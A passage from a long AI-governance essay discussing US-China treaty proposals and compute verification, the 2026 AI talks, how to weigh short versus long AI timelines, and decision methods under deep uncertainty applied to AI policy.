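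The two plans differ on what should happen if cooperation fails. If China refuses any deal, Lifland wants the United States to resume slow development and to hinder China's in the meantime. If cooperation breaks down after Plan A is signed, "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to apply, in which each side can destroy the other's AI chips and neither gains by breaking away. The draft treaty has no fallback if the United States and China can't agree, because it assumes that both lead the coalition. It allows sanctions against a country that stays out or cheats and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Such threats might deter a small country, but against the United States or China they would risk a nuclear war.

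In Plan A's scenario, the governments sign a deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The group has since shortened its forecasts, and under the new ones, a 2029 deal could come too late. This helps explain why Lifland now wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards.

### Distrust, cheating and bad rules

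The most obvious objection is that the United States and China don't trust each other. Astral Codex Ten replies that China has its own fears about AI and is currently behind, so an agreement that kept the two countries level would suit it. But the United States would have to give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own proposal. That lead looks most valuable to Americans who think superintelligence is close and controllable, so short timelines can make the United States less willing to sign.

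Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how likely it is to be caught. Let *G* be what it gains from a successful secret project, *L* what it loses if others discover the project, and *d* the chance that they do. Cheating pays if

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*,

which is the case when *d* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, it takes 90%. A leader who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing from building it and needs no deterrent. One who believes it would obey him may find the prize so large that no realistic inspection system deters him. The disagreement about alignment therefore matters here even more than the disagreement about dates.

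Random checks are quite good at catching large violations on monitored chips. Suppose inspectors examine one recorded task in every thousand, and a banned project involves 5,000 tasks. The chance that it escapes every check is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Real systems produce false alarms, for example when a fault changes a single bit of data. The parties need to agree in advance how to investigate alarms, because the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every alarm as a violation and won't deter anyone if they excuse them all.

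Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but Scher and colleagues rightly stress that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the undiscovered 1.5% would be about 30,000. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months, if their owner could link them without anyone noticing their power use.

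Plan A argues that such a secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence and would probably be discovered before then. If the chance of discovery were 30% each year, a figure invented for illustration, a ten-year project would have a 97% chance of being found, compared with 30% for a one-year project. An agreement is therefore safer if governments sign it while AI is still far from dangerous. If they wait until the last moment, a cheat needs to keep the secret for only a few months. This is the best argument for negotiating early even on long timelines, and Scher and colleagues add that waiting gives governments time to build secret data centres.

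But an early agreement may contain bad rules. Nobody knows which training runs are dangerous, and a limit that looks cautious in 2027 could seem absurd by 2040. The draft treaty lets its technical director change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, and requires a review conference every three years. Any lasting change needs the consent of both the United States and China, however, so either could keep a bad rule in place. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging model because a large majority of its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and they began to do so within three years of signing. But the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI. Since arms-control deals have often lapsed, one side leaving the agreement is a more likely failure than a bad rule staying in place.

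### The talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, though they were an obvious thing to bargain over, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

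The presidents then met in Washington and parted without a formal AI agreement, but both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before there is an emergency.

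Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel's usefulness depends on these details, because an official who receives a warning at night has to know whether to wake a minister or disconnect a data centre.

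Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen later in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would extend a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but Voice of America found no mention of it in written statements from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). A spoken promise about weapons is also close to the kind of rule that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify.

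On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, as the UK Prime Minister's Office explains in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could matter. But G20 declarations aren't binding, and on 19 November Trump had told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

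### What could be ready by 2028 and by 2036

The table gives a rough judgement of what each effort could achieve.

| Effort | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Named contacts and rehearsed alerts | A routine that survives changes of leader |
| US-China dialogue | Shared methods for testing models, perhaps a trial of monitoring devices | Verified limits on the largest training runs |
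| Manchester Compact | A declaration of principles | Common standards for tests and incident reports |
| Emergency halt | Possible after a severe shock, with crude checks | Would need many more members to last |
| Plan A | Chip registers and the first monitored data centres, if talks on them start soon | Most of its terms, if both governments still want them |
| Plan S | A halt to the largest training runs, only after a severe shock | Monitored chips nearly everywhere, with weaker control of research |

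The incident channel is the most likely of these to be ready in time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and this time the governments have started before a crisis. But because a hotline only passes on warnings, it would help in an accident with a runaway AI system and would not slow a deliberate race between the two sides.

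The Manchester Compact is unlikely to restrain anyone by 2028. It has the best chance of mattering in the longer run if it gets many countries used to disclosing incidents and accepting outside tests. That could prepare the way for binding limits, as the framework convention on ozone did, but it will come too late if superintelligence arrives in 2029.

Anything stronger within two years would probably require a frightening incident, and the effectiveness of the halt that followed would depend on the verification equipment available at the time. Inspectors could count chips immediately, but they could tell what the chips were computing only if engineers had already built and tested devices for that purpose. Engineers can start that work before either president agrees to anything.

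## How much extra weight should short timelines get?

An engineer who spends a year on monitoring devices for a treaty in 2036 can't spend that year training inspectors for an emergency halt in 2028. Governments, charities and researchers all have to divide limited time and money between possible dates. The same effort may achieve far more in one scenario than in another, so it is better to multiply the probability of each timeline by an action's leverage, the difference it would make there, than to use probability alone. A scenario with a 20% chance may therefore deserve more or less than 20% of the effort.

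Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A project that prevents 1 unit of harm only if AI arrives late has an expected value of 0.8. A project that helps only if AI arrives early has to prevent more than 4 units to beat it. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have argued about the probabilities far more than about the leverage.

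### The case for extra weight

The world would be least prepared for transformative AI if it arrived early. According to Forethought, full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 would probably come before many industries besides software had adopted much AI, before the American government had invested heavily in safety research, and before any binding international agreement covered transformative AI. Takeoff would probably be faster too, and many safeguards work less well when capabilities jump because they rely on weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones.

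Short timelines also leave fewer people with time to act. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, people now at school will have had whole careers to prepare for it. If it arrives in 2028, only people already in a position to help can do much, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort.

The near future is also easier to predict. We have a fair idea which companies would build transformative AI by 2028, and the forum post *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* notes that some people who worry about safety already work at such companies. If transformative AI arrives later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might be in charge of building it.

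Delaney adds that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one is easier than the reverse, because if AI arrives late, there is time to change course. He also points out that someone optimistic about AI overall may think most of the remaining danger lies in unusually short timelines, and should concentrate on those. A pessimist may conclude the opposite, because if disaster is almost certain when AI arrives early, effort does more good in the slower scenarios where people still have a chance.

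### Two early models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so each extra researcher helps less than the one before.

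Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. Their median answers were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. The value of work on the early problem, relative to the late one, was therefore

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more workers, so the field grows exponentially. Someone who makes the field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger at the deadline, whenever that comes. The value of extra work therefore depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. The relative value of early-scenario work falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-scenario work is worth more.

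Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The first model gives about 0.1 with everyone's lowest estimates and about 150 with their highest. We can't use the models to divide a budget, but they show that one scenario can deserve more work than another even if it is much less likely. Cotton-Barratt's early period also ran until 2035, which many forecasters now consider a likely date.

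The answer also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that technical research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because researchers could easily pick the wrong problem. Training people and building organisations are less vulnerable to this, since the resulting skills and resources can go to whatever turns out to be important. An hour spent building a movement early might yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of growth and planning, which has now passed, followed by more research on specific risks.

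The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. But funders can spend early without betting that AGI will arrive early, because a grant made today can train someone who will do their most important work in 2040.

### Forethought's case against

In Forethought's note on leverage, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenge the view that short timelines clearly deserve extra weight. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

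They split the leverage of work on preventing an AI takeover into two factors: how much the work lowers the risk, and how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictatorship or an engineered pandemic then ruins the future.

More time would let people who work on safety build their resources. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would leave it with two to six times its current resources. A slower takeoff might also let funders hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers to work on safety. But there would probably be less risk left to remove, because governments and other funders would have had longer to notice the problem. MacAskill and Taylor conclude that the potential to lower the risk is probably greatest on short timelines, at least for people who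 can start work immediately.

The second factor favours medium timelines. Extra years give institutions more warning, allow more research on how to handle advanced AI, and let people get used to AI tools. But they also give China more time to take the lead, and leave the world exposed for longer to wars and engineered pandemics that superintelligence might help prevent. To weigh these effects, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming no AI takeover and that the earlier hurdles had been cleared.

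| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They think carefully and bargain well with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
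| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about the first hurdle shows how a middle date can be the safest. In the 2027 world, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of gaining one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is (0.85 × 0.22) + (0.10 × 0.50), or about 24%. By 2035 the risk of an American coup has fallen to 10%, which more than offsets China's improved chances, and the total is about 21%. By 2045 China's chance of a decisive advantage has reached 50%, and the total rises again.

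A future without a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world on Taylor's estimates, and 54% more on MacAskill's. If the two dates were equally likely, someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could lower takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points there as in the 2035 world. The note also says that such a future is worth more in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, by 93% on Taylor's estimates and 58% on MacAskill's. However, Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

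MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers can probably beat that margin and should focus on short timelines. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

Their advice is different for people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups. That work only helps if AI doesn't take over, and they think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively suggest focusing on scenarios where advanced AI is ten or more years away. They have some doubts about this, because today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and because people who work on safety may lose influence as governments take over AI projects.

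The numbers deserve little trust. MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. Taylor's estimates drop most between 2035 and 2045 at the last hurdle, where MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" and sees hardly any drop. Readers who are less worried about Chinese leadership would also rate 2045 more highly. But their argument that leverage depends on what happens after an action succeeds doesn't rely on the numbers, and the usual case for short timelines leaves it out.

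### Preparing too early or too late

Another common argument for extra weight is that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have trained experts and built testing centres earlier than necessary, but can still use them.

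That comparison is favourable because it includes only preparations that are useful on any timeline. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can hold back defensive uses of AI as well as harmful ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

Leverage offers some protection against this, because it measures what a precaution changes, not how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and that a new reporting rule would lower its probability from 10% to 9.9% if AI arrives early. The rule is then worth 1 if AI does arrive early. With a 20% chance of that, its expected benefit is 0.2, so it isn't worth adopting at a cost of 0.5, despite the size of the catastrophe. This check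 fails if people invent a large reduction in risk, so they need to explain how the precaution would achieve it.

Sarma and colleagues still accept the asymmetry in one area, security policy. They want it based on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building tests for dangerous capabilities too early does much less harm than not having the tests when they are needed. This exception is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to every safety rule.

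### Hedging or betting

In his Forethought essay, Ord distinguishes hedging against short timelines from betting on them. Hedging means giving short timelines somewhat more of the total effort than their probability alone would justify. Betting means planning as if short timelines were certain and dropping anything that takes longer. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI safety may have started to bet.

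Betting on short timelines mainly sacrifices slow projects. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but many people who work on major risks have told him it inspired them.

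A book takes about five years to go from the first plan to having an effect on the world. On Ord's forecast, a new book has a 20% chance of coming too late, so it would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one.

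These examples are all successes, and it is hard to know in advance which book or organisation will do 100 times as much good as the alternative. Shorter timelines also reduce the value of long projects further, and on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, a five-year project would lose more than half its value. Ord accepts that the neglect of AI safety today is another reason to do direct work now, sometimes a stronger one than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

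Fear of embarrassment can bias people against both slow projects and preparing for early scenarios. Ord thinks people avoid slow projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete, even if starting was the right decision. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that people would neglect early scenarios because twenty years spent preparing for one would probably look like a waste afterwards.

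### Dividing the work

Ord compares the problem to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later, but different people can work on each. Wiblin's summary of the interview recommends that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise. Delaney similarly suggests that staff at leading AI companies focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. If he had to choose one timeline for the whole field, he would choose around the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived.

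An organisation should therefore divide its effort according to what everyone else is doing. Suppose a foundation can fund 100 researcher-years, and the probability of an early arrival is 20%. Assume, as Cotton-Barratt does, that each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same chance of success. If success is equally valuable in both scenarios, the best division puts 20% of all the work, including other people's, into the early one. The table uses invented amounts for the work others will do before each deadline. In two of the rows, success in the early scenario is worth 65% as much as in the late one, which is the ratio between MacAskill's estimates for 2027 and 2035.

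| Others' work on early arrival | Others' work on late arrival | Value of success if early, compared with late | Foundation's years on early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Equal | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 65% | 14 |
| 50 | 500 | Equal | 80 |
| 50 | 500 | 65% | 41 |
| 60 | 140 | Equal | 0 |

In the third row, the work totals 650 years, and 20% of that is 130. Others will do only 50, so the foundation should supply the other 80, which means putting 80% of its effort into a scenario with a 20% probability. In the last row, 20% of the total is 60 years, which others already cover, so the foundation should spend all its effort on a late arrival. The third row resembles Ord's view of governments, and the last row resembles his worry about the safety community. He admits he isn't sure about the safety community, because it is hard to know what everyone in the field is working on.

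## What do methods for deep uncertainty add?

A foundation that divides its researchers between preparing for an early and a late arrival of transformative AI needs a probability for each, but forecasters give very different ones. Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. The definition used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024).

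Planners in other fields have developed methods for deep uncertainty. They focus less on predicting the most likely future than on finding futures in which a plan fails, then try to change the plan so that it fails in fewer of them. In AI policy, these methods can show which disagreements about timelines affect a choice, and they sometimes identify a policy that people with different timelines can all accept. They can't determine how likely short timelines are, and someone with good reason to expect a short timeline may do worse by using them.

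### War models and flood defences

In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer models of combat to advise the American government on weapons and strategy. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain sent a task force on a long voyage south. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

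One answer was to run a model many times, each time with different assumptions, and look for the mix of ships and aircraft that worked in the most versions of the war. RAND researchers developed this idea into Robust Decision Making, or RDM.

Dutch water planners had a similar problem, because a dike has to last for decades and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Deltares, a Dutch research institute, helped develop adaptive pathways, a way of planning flood defences as a series of steps. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, names RAND and Deltares as core contributors to the study of decisions under deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues report that governments use the field's work in water planning for the Colorado River basin, flood plans in New Zealand and the Netherlands, and Costa Rica's climate targets.

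In the usual alternative, experts first agree on a forecast, and analysts then find the policy with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues object that this rewards experts for sounding more certain than they are. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that it can undermine trust. The approach also lets opponents attack the forecast without discussing the policy, which often happens in arguments about AI.

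Helgeson describes how planners can start from the decision instead. In a simplified example by Brown and colleagues, greater Boston wants its reservoirs to have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The analysts work backwards from that target to find every combination of warming and rainfall that would push the chance below 95%. Climate scientists then only have to judge whether the future will be too dry or wet enough, which is easier than forecasting the region's climate in detail. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a disastrous one.

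A legislator could treat AI timelines the same way. She would first work out the earliest date AI could arrive for a proposed law to still help, then ask forecasters how likely AI is to arrive before that date.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Analysts first frame the choice by working with the people affected to list the policies, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them, usually as a computer model. The hypothetical example of export controls that cut a rival from 40% of American computing power to 10% is simple enough to work through by hand. The controls backfire if the rival climbs back past 40% before transformative AI arrives, so the uncertainties are when it arrives and how much the rival gains on the United States each year.

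The second step is to run the policy through many futures. Real studies use hundreds or thousands, but sixteen are enough to show the idea.

| Rival's yearly gain | AI in 3 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Works | Works | Works | Backfires |
| 25% | Works | Works | Backfires | Backfires |
| 50% | Works | Backfires | Backfires | Backfires |
| 100% | Backfires | Backfires | Backfires | Backfires |

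The controls backfire in ten of the sixteen futures. That doesn't make the chance of a backfire 10 in 16, because the analyst chose the rows and columns and some are much less plausible than others.

The third step, scenario discovery, is to look for a short description of the futures in which the policy fails. A common algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice that contains few failures. Analysts judge the remaining box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. Here the box "AI takes at least five years and the rival gains at least 25% a year" contains nine futures, eight of them failures. Its coverage is 80% and its density is 89%. Changing five years to ten raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 60%. According to *Scenario Discovery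 for Urban Planning* (2025), a decision-tree algorithm called CART often does better on both measures, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

The box shows that whether the controls work depends on the rival's rate of progress as well as the date. If the rival gains 10% a year, the controls still work when AI is ten years away. Two officials who disagree about the date could therefore agree to measure how fast the rival is catching up.

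In the fourth step, analysts compare the policy with its alternatives. They often calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice, which is a break-even probability found after the model has run. In the fifth step, they revise the policy and test it again. For instance, the government might keep its ban on chipmaking machines but sell more chips once the rival's yearly gain passes 25%. The revised policy will probably fail in some other future, so analysts usually repeat the steps several times.

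### A climate study with 1,611 futures

Robalino and Lempert's early study (2000) applied the method on a realistic scale to the question of whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Economists disagree about this partly because nobody knows how easily new technologies spread without help.

Robalino and Lempert built a model of producers who choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers don't know exactly how well each technology works and learn partly from one another, so a good technology may spread slowly because few have tried it. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert kept only futures consistent with the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, and used a search algorithm to pick a set that differed from one another as much as possible. This gave 1,611 futures, whose mid-21st-century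 emissions differed by up to tenfold.

They tested four strategies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax and the subsidy adjusted to events. The tax rose each year but fell back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market.

Doing nothing and subsidising without a tax were consistently worse than a tax alone or a tax combined with a subsidy. To compare the two better policies, Robalino and Lempert identified the five inputs that most affected emissions. Four concerned how easily technologies spread, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did slightly better than the combination when technologies spread easily and the damage was small. In the other futures, the combination did much better.

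Finally, they used an algorithm to search the inputs they had not yet examined for a plausible future that would overturn this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This doesn't prove the conclusion, because every future came from the same model. But the analysis did show supporters of the tax alone that their position depends on believing that technologies spread easily and that climate change will do little damage. There is less evidence that the method helps governments make better decisions, because researchers have evaluated it only a few times.

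### Pathways, assumptions and gaps

Planners who use adaptive pathways assume that every measure eventually stops being good enough. A barrier built for a sea-level rise of 50 centimetres works until the sea has risen that far, whether this happens in 2060 or 2110. Planners map the available measures, the conditions under which each stops working, and the others that could replace it. They choose a first step that leaves good options open.

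This suits AI because the same sequence of measures can work whether advanced AI arrives early or late. A government could begin with a duty to publish safety plans, move on to mandatory tests and end with limits on training, as quickly as events require. But it has to start each step early enough to finish in time. If a new sea barrier is needed once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year and the barrier takes 15 years to build, construction has to begin when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. There is much less warning with AI. If the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every seven months and a law takes two years, legislators must act when those tasks are about a tenth as long as the ones that worry them, and the danger may still look remote.

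RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and list the assumptions it needs to succeed. They pick out those that might become false during the plan's lifetime, and for each they look for ways to keep it true, ways to cope if it becomes false, and signs that this is happening. The American ban on selling lithography machines to China, for example, assumes that China can't soon build advanced ones itself. The government could restrict exports of key components to keep that assumption true, and watch for the first commercial chips made with a Chinese machine. The method needs no computer model, so even a small ministry could use it.

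Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a policy stops being acceptable. As an invented example, suppose policy A does more good than harm if AI arrives between 2027 and 2036, and policy B does if it arrives between 2030 and 2045. If the best estimate is 2032, A tolerates an error of four years in either direction and B only two, so A is more robust. If the best estimate is 2036, A tolerates no delay and B tolerates an error of six years in either direction, so B is more robust. The ranking therefore depends on the best estimate, which is a drawback when the method is meant for people who don't trust their estimates.

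### Regret with three arrival dates

Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best choice for that future. The next table compares three invented policies. "Strict now" imposes tough limits on AI development immediately. "Wait" does nothing for now. "Adaptive" starts with mild rules and tightens them when an observable event named in advance, called a trigger, occurs. Each cell shows the payoff, followed by the regret in brackets.

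| Policy | AI by 2028 | AI in 2029–2035 | AI later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict now | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | −6 (12) | 12 |
| Wait | −8 (16) | 0 (6) | 6 (0) | 16 |
| Adaptive | 4 (4) | 5 (1) | 3 (3) | 4 |

If AI arrives later, for example, waiting has the best payoff, 6. Strict rules would have a payoff of −6, so their regret is 12. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the adaptive one. Its payoff is never far below the best for any of the three dates, though it is not the best policy for any of them.

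Minimax regret is only one of several rules for choosing without probabilities, and they don't always agree.

| Rule | Strict now | Wait | Adaptive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | −6 | −8 | 3 | Adaptive |
| Smallest largest regret | 12 | 16 | 4 | Adaptive |
| Best average, all futures weighted equally | 2.7 | −0.7 | 4 | Adaptive |
| Best policy in the most futures | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Strict now |
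| Regret of 5 or less in the most futures | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Adaptive |

Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst payoffs, and the user chooses the weights. It selects strict rules here if the best payoff gets more than 75% of the weight. RDM studies often use something like the last rule in the table, because it rewards a policy for doing reasonably well in many futures and prevents one extreme case from determining the result.

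### When the robust choice is a mistake

Suppose someone gives the three dates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Strict rules then have an expected value of (0.7 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) − (0.1 × 6) = 6.2, and the adaptive policy has 4.1. If those probabilities are well founded and she follows minimax regret, she gives up 2.1 in expected value to protect against a late arrival she considers unlikely.

One remedy is to try several sets of probabilities instead of trusting one or using none. The second row of the table roughly matches Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which he has since shortened. The other rows are invented.

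| Probability of AI by 2028 / 2029–2035 / later | Strict now | Wait | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | **6.2** | −5.0 | 4.1 |
| 28% / 45% / 27% | 3.3 | −0.6 | **4.2** |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | −1.0 | 2.8 | **3.7** |
| 2% / 8% / 90% | −4.8 | **5.2** | 3.2 |

The adaptive policy has the highest expected value in the two middle rows, so forecasters who disagree substantially about dates could still agree on it. Only people who are fairly sure of an early or a late arrival should reject it. I would put more weight on this kind of agreement than on any single rule from the previous table, although with different payoffs the range of forecasts that favor the adaptive policy could be much narrower.

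The adaptive policy also has to work as planned. If the trigger fires too late when AI arrives by 2028, the policy might earn −4 instead of 4. Its regret for that date would then rise from 4 to 12, and minimax regret would no longer favour it over strict rules. Minimax regret also ignores how likely the delay is, so once analysts include a late trigger among the possible futures, a 1% chance of it matters as much as a 90% chance.

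Probabilities are more informative here. With the probabilities in the second row, the adaptive policy beats strict rules only if the trigger has at least about a 62% chance of firing in time. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, explains why it might not. When everyone has reasons to keep information secret, warning signs may appear only when it is already time to act. Governments would then have to spend heavily on preparing for many events that never happen.

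### Attempts to use the methods on AI

The two-part EA Forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces AI governance researchers to these methods and gives the most detailed plan for applying them. The second article proposes a model in which AI companies, regulators, governments and the public each follow their own rules of behaviour. The model would include uncertainties such as the speed of takeoff, the number of secret laboratories and the computing power that AGI needs, along with policies such as chip monitoring, audits and licences. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that do well in the most dangerous futures, and analysts would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The series describes its examples as rough and preliminary, and it reports no results because nobody had built the model.

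The LessWrong proposal, which cites work from 2026, suggests that a consultancy or a free software project could build a shared model for think tanks. Its author was "not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance at the moment". Since then, no published study seems to have applied every step of RDM to an AI policy. The proposal also notes that if many think tanks relied on the same model, they would all miss whatever it left out.

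Other writers recommend the general approach without running a model. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and change their rules quickly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the field's "most underutilised tools". *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) criticises the EU for writing its AI Act after consultations and legal analysis, but without simulating how companies might adapt to it.

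Some researchers have simulated AI policy for other purposes. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to test whether language models playing interest groups can forecast which policies will pass and whom they will affect. RDM, by contrast, tries to do without prediction. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) presents generative AI as a way to compare many policy options early on, but warns that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them.

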